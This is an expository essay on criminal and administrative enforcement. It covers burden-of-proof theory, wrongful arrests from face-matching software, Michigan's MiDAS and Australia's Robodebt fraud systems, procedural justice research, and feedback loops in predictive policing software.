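American courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Justice John Harlan of the US Supreme Court explained in 1970 that society considers it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Kaplow rejects this way of setting the standard and argues that courts should require whatever strength of evidence leads to the best behaviour outside the courtroom. A lower requirement deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages lawful acts that might be mistaken for them, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. For example, someone with irregular earnings might not claim a benefit they are entitled to because they fear being falsely accused of fraud.

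Kaplow's case is strongest against rules that depend only on how likely the defendant is to be guilty. In the screening example, 900 of the 1,890 people flagged are cheats, so a flagged person has a 48 percent chance of being guilty. A civil court that required guilt to be more likely than not would have to clear them all. If 2,000 people had cheated instead of 1,000, the software would have flagged 1,800 cheats and 980 honest people. The chance of guilt would then be 65 percent, and the court could fine all of them on the same evidence. Such a rule makes it harder to punish anyone when fewer people cheat, which has little to do with whether punishing people on that evidence does any good.

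In Kaplow's approach, the suffering of an innocent person sent to prison counts as a harm, and so does the discouragement of others who fear the same mistake. But an innocent prisoner's suffering counts no more than a guilty one's. Kaplow sees no separate wrong in convicting the innocent that would justify letting many more crimes happen. A defender of the traditional view can reply that a conviction is a public statement that the defendant did something. On this view, defendants are entitled not to have the state make that statement, or punish them because of it, without good reason to think it true, regardless of the effect on other people's incentives.

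The two views differ most when people cannot avoid the mistake by changing their behavior. People can protect themselves from a false accusation of tax fraud by keeping better records or staying out of complicated businesses, and economists can measure the resulting losses. Polinsky and Shavell note that such people often take more care than is socially worthwhile. But somebody who resembles a stranger in a photograph can do nothing to prevent a mistaken identification. A wrongful arrest of this kind does not discourage lawful activity, so it lacks one of the main harms that Kaplow weighs against deterrence.

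### Face matches and the wrong suspect

Face-matching software has led police to arrest several people in this way. Because the software searches a large database, even a tiny error rate can produce innocent candidates. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten lookalikes. If the offender's photograph isn't in the database, all the candidates are innocent.

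In 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, for trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a database had flagged him as a 93 percent match. Such a figure measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up, but this second piece of evidence depended on the first. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, and a witness comparing him with random strangers was likely to choose him for the same reason.

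Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Dillon is now suing. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents him, says police did not tell the court that another employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of licence-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. When police arrest the wrong person for a real crime, they make both of the model's errors at once, because the offender also escapes.

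The latest count, in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026), is 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false face match. This is an advocacy group's unofficial tally of cases that became public, and the real number is probably higher. In April, *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, named the first 14. Their list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024. The count doesn't show how often face matching goes wrong, which would require knowing how many searches police make and how many identify the right person. Witnesses also pick out innocent people without software.

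The cases do show how little checking police sometimes did. Most of the known victims are Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies that found more false matches for people of color, women, and the young and old. But police could have spotted many of the mistakes without knowing anything about the software. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Line-ups built around a face match contributed to at least seven of the arrests.

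Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 for bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face-matching software and replied with her name. Detectives in three counties compared the photographs and thought they looked similar. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. She lost her job. When the last charges collapsed, the authorities released her in December with no phone or money, halfway across the country from her home.

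A few hours spent checking where she had been would probably have prevented all this. The police would have had to pay for those hours, but the six months she lost did not come out of their budget. Dillon had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out on bond, and he lost income during months of prosecution. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, counts at least three cases reported in the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a false match.

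A lawsuit can make the police pay for some of the harm, but only years later and only if it succeeds. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent 10 hours in jail. A judge dismissed her case, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective.

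Osorio's case has got further. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a November ruling that let him sue the detective who had him arrested for check fraud. The judge wrote that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective's department already had a policy of treating face matches as leads that could not establish identity, so an inexpensive safeguard existed and someone skipped it.

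### Benefit agencies that left the checking to the accused

Face matching has harmed a small number of people very badly, but two automated systems for recovering benefits harmed far more people. Neither was a policing system, but the governments that used them openly hoped to save money, and there are official figures on how often each system was wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013, partly to lower running costs. For almost two years, the agency used it to accuse people of fraud and decide their cases, often without any human involvement. The system checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for part of that time and then lost the job seemed to have hidden income while claiming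 benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

In 2017 the agency finished reviewing 62,784 of these fraud findings. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong too. A legal duty to have a human review each decision therefore does little to protect people if the reviewer mostly accepts what the computer has found. Altogether, the state had wrongly accused about 44,000 people of fraud.

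These percentages are the share of accusations that were false (52 percent in the screening example), whereas the model's *ε*C is the share of honest claimants whom the system accused. An agency can point to a low rate of false accusations among all claimants even when most of the people it punishes are innocent.

Severe penalties can make such errors worse. Under the theory, a fine of four times the gain makes up for the fraud that goes undetected. But an innocent person who missed a message in an old account owed the same multiple as a cheat, and had to find a lawyer or appeal to get out of it. The state refunded about $21 million. It fought a class action for years, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. By the time the state settled for $20 million, some people had gone bankrupt.

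Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with earnings on a larger scale. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden A$13,000 while claiming. Even if the student had reported every dollar correctly, they would get a letter asking them to explain the difference.

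Before the scheme, officials who found a difference of this kind often got the payslips from the employer. Robodebt made this the recipient's job, sometimes for work done years earlier. If recipients could not produce the records or did not reply, the government used the average to calculate a debt. Much of the saving came from shifting the checking to recipients, whose unpaid work did not appear in the department's budget.

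The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some had been paid incorrectly and may have owed money, but the government could not tell who did from the averages. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" as well as illegal. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts.

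The scheme also lost money, although the government had adopted it to save billions. According to the commission's report, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million. The government refunded the money it had collected, agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers, including the people it had wrongly pursued, funded both the scheme and these payments.

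## Can enforcement that saves money lose the public's cooperation?

Robodebt's costs became public because courts and a royal commission put figures on them. An enforcement agency can also lose the public's unpaid help, which never appears in its accounts. Police usually learn of a burglary because the victim calls them, and they often find the burglar because a neighbour saw something and is willing to tell them. If people stop calling and talking, the police catch fewer offenders for the same money.

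### How lost trust lowers the chance of detection

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year. Victims report 600 of them, and the police solve 15 percent of those, or 90, largely because neighbours talk to detectives. The probability of detection, *p*, is 9 percent. The police then start stopping large numbers of young men on the street, which costs little and produces many arrests. Residents resent the stops, and victims now report only 500 burglaries. Because fewer neighbours will talk, the police solve only 12 percent of those, or 60. The city employs as many detectives as before, but *p* has fallen to 6 percent. To restore the expected sanction, courts would have to make sentences 50 percent longer.

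Much of this loss does not appear in police figures. Recorded burglary has fallen by a sixth, which looks like success. If victims had reported fewer burglaries but neighbours had kept talking to the police, the police would still have solved 15 percent of recorded cases, so the usual measure of *p* would not have changed.

Becker's theory can account for the loss of trust. Catching offenders costs more when nobody will talk to the police, so a planner who looked far enough ahead would try to maintain trust. But suppose the street stops save $300,000 a year, while the loss of trust costs nothing in the first year, $200,000 in the second and $500,000 in each year after that. The city is $400,000 ahead after two years but $200,000 behind after five. A police chief with a two-year contract will choose the stops, and so will a planner who relies on a program that predicts only next year's arrests.

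*The Limits of Procedural Justice* (Thacher, 2019) cites a case from the historian Wilbur Miller. In the late nineteenth century, neighbours warned illegal distillers when US federal liquor-tax agents were coming, and few people would serve as informants, witnesses or jurors. The agents eventually won cooperation by enforcing the law less strictly. They tacitly agreed to pursue only people who knew they were breaking it, often granted clemency, and limited the property they seized.

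### Why people help the police

According to the psychologist Tom Tyler's procedural justice theory, people obey and help legal authorities largely because they think the authorities treat people fairly. They judge fairness by whether they get a chance to tell their side (voice) and whether officials decide on the facts without bias (neutrality), treat them with respect, and seem to have trustworthy motives.

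Suppose two officers stop drivers for speeding and impose the same fine, but one explains the stop and listens to the driver's account, while the other is rude. Tyler's theory predicts that the first officer's driver is more likely to regard the police as legitimate, meaning entitled to obedience, and will therefore be more willing to obey the law and to report a burglary later.

Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that threats can deter people, but point out that the police must keep up expensive surveillance to make those threats credible. In a survey of Chicago residents, people who thought they were likely to be punished obeyed the law more, but belief in the authorities' legitimacy had a stronger influence. The same was true in a later national survey, where legitimacy mattered even more for cooperation than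 for obedience. This makes sense because fear of punishment may stop people from stealing but gives them no reason to report somebody else's theft.

### Sentences that people think are undeserved

People also judge how the law treats offenders. In *The Utility of Desert*, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argue that criminal law controls crime partly through its moral credibility, its reputation for punishing the right people by the right amount. They conclude that a government loses some control over crime when its punishments depart from what the community thinks offenders deserve.

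This gives an economist a reason to care about proportionality. A woman who sees a teenager break into a shop may keep quiet if she expects a court to imprison him for ten years. Her silence lowers *p*, just as a juror's reluctance to convict does.

Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) found in *The Disutility of Injustice* that popular American crime-control rules, including three-strikes laws, severe drug penalties and the trial of juveniles as adults, seriously conflict with ordinary people's sense of justice. In further studies, they had participants read about seven cases they expected to disillusion them with the law. They concluded that such injustices make people less willing to cooperate and comply. But outside a study, many people never learn what sentences courts impose, so a harsh penalty may damage the law's reputation less than these results suggest.

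The theory also ties punishment to public opinion, which can be unjust. If most people in a town despise a minority and think its members deserve harsher sentences, a government could gain the majority's cooperation by imposing them. Robinson concedes in *Empirical Desert* that people's shared intuitions about justice can be wrong, but he thinks following them would still bring punishments closer to what offenders really deserve than any other workable principle would. Critics such as Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein challenge the theory in *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013), and Robinson and Holcomb reply that every alternative has greater flaws.

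### Does fair treatment cause cooperation?

Much of the evidence for Tyler's theory comes from surveys. People who think the police act fairly tend to regard them as legitimate, and people who regard them as legitimate tend to say that they obey the law and help the police. These correlations do not show that fairer policing would make anyone more helpful. Thacher suggests that some people may acquire a strong commitment to social order early in life, which would lead them both to view the police favorably and to obey the law.

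Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, go further, arguing that people form their opinion of the police over a lifetime, shaped by family, community and history, so a few polite encounters may not change it. They also doubt that fair treatment would reduce crimes such as burglary and assault, because the laws against them have long been widely accepted. This second doubt does less to weaken the claim about cooperation, since a witness who thinks burglary is wrong may still distrust the detective.

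The surveys also have trouble separating fair treatment from fair results. Thacher notes that the most widely cited one, which Tyler co-wrote, measured fair treatment partly by asking whether the police treat everyone in the community equally, and fair results partly by asking whether minority residents get worse service than white residents. Many respondents probably had the same thing in mind when they answered both questions. Robert Worden and Sarah McLean avoided part of this problem by watching video of police encounters. They found that an officer's observable fairness affected people's trust much less than the outcome did.

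Experiments could settle whether fair treatment causes the difference. In many of them, participants read about or watch an encounter with an officer and then give their opinion of the police. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance* warns that inferring causes from such designs is hard. For example, someone who reads about a polite officer may also assume that the officer had a good reason for the stop. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) also finds key limitations in this research. A doctoral thesis by Posch, which uses a randomized trial in Scotland and online experiments, concludes that procedural justice does play a central causal role.

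### A trial on 120 streets

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested training patrol officers in procedural justice, or fair treatment. They chose 40 high-crime residential streets in each of Tucson, Houston, and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They paired 28 officers by background and randomly gave one of each pair 40 hours of the training. The other 14 had half a day of training on patrol tactics. For nine months, the officers trained in procedural justice patrolled a randomly chosen half of the streets, and the others patrolled the rest.

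Observers rode with officers on 129 shifts without knowing which officers had the training. The trained officers gave people more chance to speak, were more neutral and showed more respect. They also made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime on their streets was 14 percent lower than on the comparison streets, after allowing for earlier differences.

Part of the fall in recorded crime may not be real, because officers who make fewer arrests may also record fewer crimes. Residents' calls about crime were about 9 percent lower, but that difference could be due to chance. In Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests, the fall in recorded crime was larger than average, so changes in arrests are unlikely to explain all of it.

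Residents of the comparison streets were more likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. But the training had no measurable effect on whether residents saw the police as legitimate, and in Tyler's theory legitimacy links fair treatment to cooperation. One possible reason is that officers without the training still answered emergency calls on the same streets and accounted for roughly 40 to 50 percent of the police time there.

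The training took 560 hours of officers' time, plus an hour's refresher for each officer. A department that judged officers by their arrests would have concluded that it had paid for training that made 14 of them worse at their jobs.

Other trials give some support to the link with cooperation. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarizes a review of 28 studies of police training that included some element of procedural justice. The odds that people reported complying and cooperating were 62 percent higher when they dealt with officers in the training programmes. The estimated effect on legitimacy was nearly as large but could be due to chance. It came from only seven evaluations, which may be too few to show a clear effect.

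Trust and cooperation can also move in opposite directions. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* describes a study in St. Louis County, Missouri, where extra patrols reduced residents' trust in the short term but made them more likely to cooperate in the long term. Calls to the police fell by 5 percent, perhaps partly because some residents no longer bothered to call. In other areas, where the police tried to solve the problems behind repeated crimes, calls fell by 7 percent with no significant short-term loss of trust.

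None of these studies measured how far *p* falls when people lose trust in the police. A planner who wanted to add lost trust to Becker's social loss would have to guess what that trust was worth, and planners often leave out losses they can't estimate.

### When software chooses the street or the suspect

Forecasting software could help or harm the police by Tyler's criteria. A forecast that applies the same rule to every street may seem more neutral than a sergeant's hunch. But it gives residents no chance to tell their side, and an officer who doesn't know why the software picked a street can't explain the choice to them.

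Residents often can't find out for themselves either. Lungu's *Predictive policing AI is on the rise* cites a finding by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that many cities had no public documents on how their predictive software worked, what data it used or how anyone evaluated the results. By contrast, San José, California, requires its AI tools to be effective, equitable and transparent to the public, and city departments must assess the risks before they adopt one.

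Person-based systems can alienate the people whose help the police most need. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, listed people it considered likely to commit crimes and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. Lungu reports that deputies visited more than 1,000 residents, including minors, and cited people for overgrown grass and missing mailbox numbers. If the list was accurate, these households were also among the most likely to know something about local crime. Four residents sued, and in the settlement the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

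*A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) recommends that police measure how patrol software affects public trust and change the system if trust falls. If the police can't use the software without irreparably damaging trust, the paper advises them to consider another way of analysing crime.

### Can the police seem legitimate without being legitimate?

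A department that valued public trust only because it helped to catch offenders would want that trust whether or not the department deserved it. Tyler defines legitimacy by what people believe about an authority, but in the normative sense an authority is legitimate only if it is entitled to use its power. A good public relations campaign can improve people's beliefs about an authority without giving it that entitlement.

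Garry McCarthy, who became head of the Chicago police in 2011, summed up procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it." He wanted officers to "sell" each street stop by explaining the reason for it to the pedestrian, and the city set out to train thousands of officers in fair treatment. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. Thacher cites an ACLU analysis suggesting that in nearly half of stops, officers had not recorded reasonable suspicion, the legal ground for stopping someone.

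People stopped by the police often can't tell whether the stop is lawful. Allan Lind, who has worked with Tyler, thinks they use fair treatment as a clue that the decision is fair. That is sensible if respectful officers usually have good grounds for their stops. But the clue becomes less reliable when a police chief trains officers to be respectful while pressing them to make more stops.

Officers can also hear people out without letting what they say affect the outcome. Thacher quotes training guidance on giving people a voice, under which officers should show interest in what people say "even if it is not going to change anything". The survey that Tyler co-wrote measured the benefits of legitimacy partly by asking whether police should be able to search homes for stolen property or drugs without a judge's permission. Public support for such searches would make police work cheaper without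 making the searches right.

Thacher agrees that officers should treat people with respect, but thinks that police reform should first address when officers may stop, search or arrest anyone. In Milwaukee, police also made many more traffic stops, but the department encouraged officers to give warnings instead of tickets and to avoid intrusive searches. The stops were still a burden, but they were less likely to end in a fine or an arrest.

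An agency can be more concerned about its reputation than about the person it has harmed, as the case of Angela Lipps shows. Police jailed Lipps after a false face match. Vagle (2026) reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that police in West Fargo, North Dakota, apologized for any effect on the community's trust but did not apologize to Lipps.

### Publicity, reasons and a say

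A government should publish its enforcement rules even if secret rules would deter people just as well. If the rules are secret, people can't tell whether officials apply them to everyone, and voters can't demand better ones. A city may still keep tonight's patrol routes secret, because drivers who knew them would park illegally wherever the attendants weren't, but that reason doesn't justify hiding the size of the fine or the existence of its patrol software.

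Officials should also give reasons, partly so that people can answer them. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but such proof is useful only if someone explains the accusation and checks the answer. The police did not know exactly how the software had selected her, so they could not have explained this to her. Guilty people deserve reasons too, even if they are sure to obey without them. A court that gave every offender the right sentence but refused to say why would deny them any chance to see that it was justified.

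The public needs a say because somebody has to decide which crimes matter most. Purves and Jenkins imagine a police department without the resources to deal fully with a rash of car thefts, a rise in sexual assaults on a college campus, and drunkenness in the bar district. A forecast may show where each is likely to happen, but not how much each matters. If a software company chooses which crimes to forecast, it makes part of this decision for the city. A majority may vote for unfairly harsh policing of a minority, so Purves and Jenkins also require the police to respect constitutional rights, use proportionate means and enforce the law equally.

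### The case for judging police by results

Someone whose house has been burgled twice this year may care much more about the police catching the burglars than about a public meeting. Meetings, hearings and written reasons cost money that could pay for patrols. A city that consults everyone while burglary gets worse is also failing its residents.

Purves and Jenkins accept part of this argument. They hold that a police force must be reasonably competent to be legitimate, and that a force that never solved a case would lose its right to use its powers. But competence is only one of their conditions for legitimacy. Catching burglars does not entitle the police to search homes without a judge's permission, just as a high success rate does not entitle a surgeon to operate on people who refuse.

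Lower crime alone has also done little to raise confidence in the American police. Tyler and colleagues report that the rate of violent crime fell by 48 percent after 1993, but the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police rose only from 52 percent in 1993 to 53 percent in 2014. Among Black Americans, that share was 34 percent in 1994 and 31 percent in 2014.

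The police also have to show that they caused the results. New York's police stopped and frisked large numbers of people, most of them people of colour, while crime in the city was falling. Purves and Jenkins cite evidence that other factors caused the fall. If that is right, the stops burdened the people searched and did little to make anyone safer.

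## What happens when software decides where police look?

New York's police could count how many street stops turned up a weapon, but not how many people left a gun at home because they feared a stop. Software can easily improve the first number by sending officers to drivers or streets similar to those that have produced the most finds. This raises the hit rate, the share of stops, searches or audits that find an offence, but crime can rise at the same time.

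### More finds and more crime

Suppose a town has two groups of 10,000 people each, with 800 offenders in the first and 400 in the second. The police search 500 people a year from each group, chosen at random. They find an offender in 8 percent of searches in the first group and 4 percent in the second. That makes 60 finds in 1,000 searches, a hit rate of 6 percent.

An analyst points out that searches of the first group succeed twice as often, so the police move 300 searches from the second group to the first. The first group's offending falls by 5 percent, or 40 people, because its members are now more likely to be searched. The second group's risk of being searched falls by more than half, and its offending rises by 15 percent, or 60 people. The police now catch 70 offenders instead of 60, and the hit rate rises to 7 percent, but the number of offenders in the town also rises, from 1,200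 to 1,220.

The table adds what would happen if the police moved 300 searches the other way, assuming equal and opposite effects.

| Searches of first group | Searches of second group | Offenders in the town | Offenders caught | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 1,180 | 44 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 500 | 1,200 | 60 | 6% |
| 800 | 200 | 1,220 | 70 | 7% |

The policy with the least crime has the lowest hit rate. A commander who judged searches by their hit rate would choose the policy in the bottom row, and could cite its hit rate as evidence that it was working.

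The hit rate depends on how many people in a group already offend, while deterrence depends on how many of them would stop if searches became more likely and how many others would start if searches became rarer. If people in the first group offend because they have few other ways to earn a living, extra searches will catch many of them and deter few. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt made this argument in *Against Prediction* (2007). He pointed out that the case for profiling assumes the profiled group responds to policing at least as much as everyone else, and that there was little evidence for this.

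If the number of offenders in the second group rose by only 5 percent, or 20 people, moving the searches would instead reduce the total number of offenders by 20 and still raise the hit rate. A police force therefore can't tell from its hit rate whether it has chosen the right targets. It would have to know how each group responds to a change in searches, which is much harder to measure than the number of searches that succeed.

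Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, works out exactly when crime falls if the police must search two groups at the same rate. In the model, people choose between crime and legal work based on what they could earn legally and their chance of being searched. The effect of equal searches depends on how many people in each group are close to switching between the two. In the town above, a rule requiring equal searches would move the police from the bottom row to the middle one, which would make searches fairer and cut crime by 20.

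But to minimize crime, police would have to search the second group four times as often as the first, even though it started with half as many offenders. Its law-abiding members could reasonably object that they were being searched because their neighbours are easier to deter. Minimizing crime corrects the mistake in the hit rate but, like the hit rate, does not account for how the searches fall on innocent people.

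Economists have also used hit rates to test whether officers are prejudiced. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd assumed that officers try to find drugs as often as they can in the time they have. Such officers search whichever group is more likely to be carrying drugs. Drivers in that group respond by carrying drugs less often, until searches of every group succeed equally often. If searches of Black drivers still succeed less often than searches of white drivers, officers must be accepting fewer finds in order to search Black drivers, which suggests prejudice.

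On a Maryland highway, about 63 percent of the drivers police searched were Black, compared with about 18 percent of drivers on the road. Police found drugs on 34 percent of the Black drivers they searched and 32 percent of the white ones, so by this test the officers were not prejudiced against Black drivers. Coviello and Persico reached a similar conclusion about New York's stop and frisk programme, because officers stopped white people even though those stops were less productive.

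The test can clear officers of prejudice without showing that their searches did any good. It assumes that officers maximize finds, the objective that raised crime in the town above. Dominitz and Knowles (2005) found that if police try to minimize crime instead, hit rates can still reveal prejudice, but only if researchers can verify certain facts about how criminality varies within each race. Whatever the officers' motives, law-abiding Black drivers in Maryland underwent far more searches than law-abiding white drivers did.

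Rewarding officers more strongly for results can also backfire. In the model from *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), strengthening police incentives reduces crime up to a point, after which it increases both crime and the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. One possible reason is that officers under pressure to make arrests also arrest more innocent people, which weakens deterrence.

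Moving the searches also distorts the town's records. In the bottom row of the table, the first group has 62 percent of the offenders but makes up 87 percent of the people caught. An analyst who looked only at arrests would think the first group had more than six times as many offenders as the second, when it has less than twice as many. If the police then moved more searches to the first group, the next year's arrests would be even more lopsided, a process Harcourt called a ratchet.

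### How a place-based forecast works

The earthquake method that Ferguson described to the National Academies gives each square on the map its own rate of crime, which changes from day to day. George Mohler and his colleagues developed it, and it became the basis of a commercial program called PredPol. In a simplified form, the rate in a square on day *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

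The first term, *μ*, is the square's background rate. The sum runs over all past crimes in the square, and *t*ᵢ is the date of each one. Each crime sets off *θ* further crimes on average, and *ω* determines how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has one burglary every 100 days on average, so *μ* is 0.01 per day. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1, a burglary adds 0.02 to the rate, which triples it. The extra risk falls by half after a week and is almost gone after a month. Each day the program ranks the squares by their current rates and puts perhaps the top 20 on the map that officers take on patrol. Older hot-spot maps show where crimes were densest over a recent period, such as a month, and count yesterday's burglary the same as one from three weeks ago.

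The stated aim of both methods is to reduce crime, and both use recorded crimes as a proxy for all crimes. Victims report many burglaries whether or not police patrol the area. But people rarely report drug sales, so police record these mostly where they patrol.

### Two districts and an urn

Suppose crime in two districts stays constant, and the average patrol finds 0.6 crimes in the first and 0.5 in the second. The first district then has about 55 percent of the crime that patrols can find. The police begin with 50 patrols in each district and find 30 crimes in the first and 25 in the second. The next month they divide the patrols in proportion to the crimes found, and find about 33 and 23. The first district now accounts for 59 percent of recorded crime, so it gets 59 percent of the patrols. After twelve such updates, it gets about 90 percent of them.

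In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) prove that this kind of loop occurs, using a model based on an urn of coloured balls. Each colour represents a neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to that neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, which makes them more likely to draw that neighbourhood again.

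Let *x* be the share of red balls, and let *r* and *b* be the chances that an officer finds a crime in the red and blue neighbourhoods. On average, the share of new balls that are red is

*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*b*)

This is larger than *x* whenever *r* is even slightly larger than *b*. The red share therefore keeps rising until nearly every patrol goes to the red neighbourhood. If *r* and *b* are equal, the share can settle almost anywhere, depending largely on the luck of the first few draws.

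Adding the crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it. Ensign and Friedler propose correcting the data before they enter the program, by giving less weight to crimes police discover in places they were more likely to patrol. In the two-district example, 30 crimes from 50 patrols would then count the same as 3 crimes from 5 patrols, and the estimates would stay at 0.6 and 0.5 however the police divided their patrols.

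The remedy requires at least a few patrols in every district, since a district that nobody visits produces no discoveries to correct. Those patrols find less crime than they would in the busiest districts, so a commander who wanted to find the most crime this month would cancel them. The corrected figure also counts only what patrols find. If officers search for drug use on a housing estate but overlook it on a university campus, the campus will still seem to have less of it.

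The urn model also leaves out deterrence, since its patrols can discover crimes but not prevent them. If patrols prevent some offences, as the hot-spot experiments suggest, a heavily patrolled neighbourhood will produce fewer discoveries and the feedback loop will weaken. The forecast will then seem least accurate where patrols prevented the most crime.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how skewed records could affect predictive policing by running PredPol's published algorithm on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. To see what the police might have missed, they used a national survey of drug use and data on Oakland's population to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

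The estimated drug users lived all over Oakland, but the police had recorded most drug offences in a few poor and largely non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm sent the simulated patrols back to those neighbourhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these extra crimes to the data, the algorithm predicted still more crime in the same places.

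The comparison isn't exact, because the survey measured drug use while police records also include dealing, which may be more concentrated. Police also used the program mainly against burglary and car theft, which victims often report, so drug offences are an unfavourable test of it. The study is strong evidence that the algorithm reproduces a bias in its data, but it doesn't show how biased burglary records are.

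Victims' reports can skew a forecast too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Nil-Jana Akpinar and co-authors, who simulated crime in Bogotá and then removed the share that victims in each district would not have reported. Two forecasting methods predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people report less, regardless of how much crime those districts had. A neighbourhood whose residents have stopped calling the police out of distrust would therefore get less protection from burglars, a different injustice from the one in Oakland.

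Researchers also disagree about whether the data or the algorithm is to blame. Adriane Chapman and co-authors scattered invented crimes at random over a map, so that no place was really more dangerous than another, and ran PredPol on them. After 48 simulated days, hot spots had appeared. They blamed the model's assumption that one burglary makes another nearby more likely. But when they removed the feedback from patrols, no hot spots formed. Semsar and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The simulated police could visit only ten areas, so some areas were bound to get more attention than others.

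### An unexpected result in Baltimore

A city deciding whether to buy forecasting software needs to know how it compares with the maps the police already use. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with two hot-spot maps in a simulation of Baltimore, a segregated city whose police began using predictive software around 2018. One map used the past month's crimes, and the other used at least a year's.

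The simulation ran for 300 days from January 2019. Each day, each method placed officers among the city's neighbourhoods, 40 in some settings and 400 in others, and the simulation then replayed the crimes the city had recorded for that day. Each officer had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day's forecast. In half of the settings, the simulation also added a random 40 percent of all crimes to represent reports from the public. Semsar and colleagues tested all types of crime and aggravated assaults only, which gave eight settings in total, and ran each setting 20 times.

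All three methods had feedback loops, as the researchers expected, but PredPol did better than the older hot-spot maps on most measures. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. A campaign that persuaded Baltimore to go back to the older maps might therefore have made the city's policing less fair.

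PredPol's advantage may not last. Under PredPol, the distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer-history map. By the last day, the longer-history map was detecting the most crimes in six settings. Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation for longer because the real pattern of crime would also have changed, and they could not have separated the effects of that change from those of the loop.

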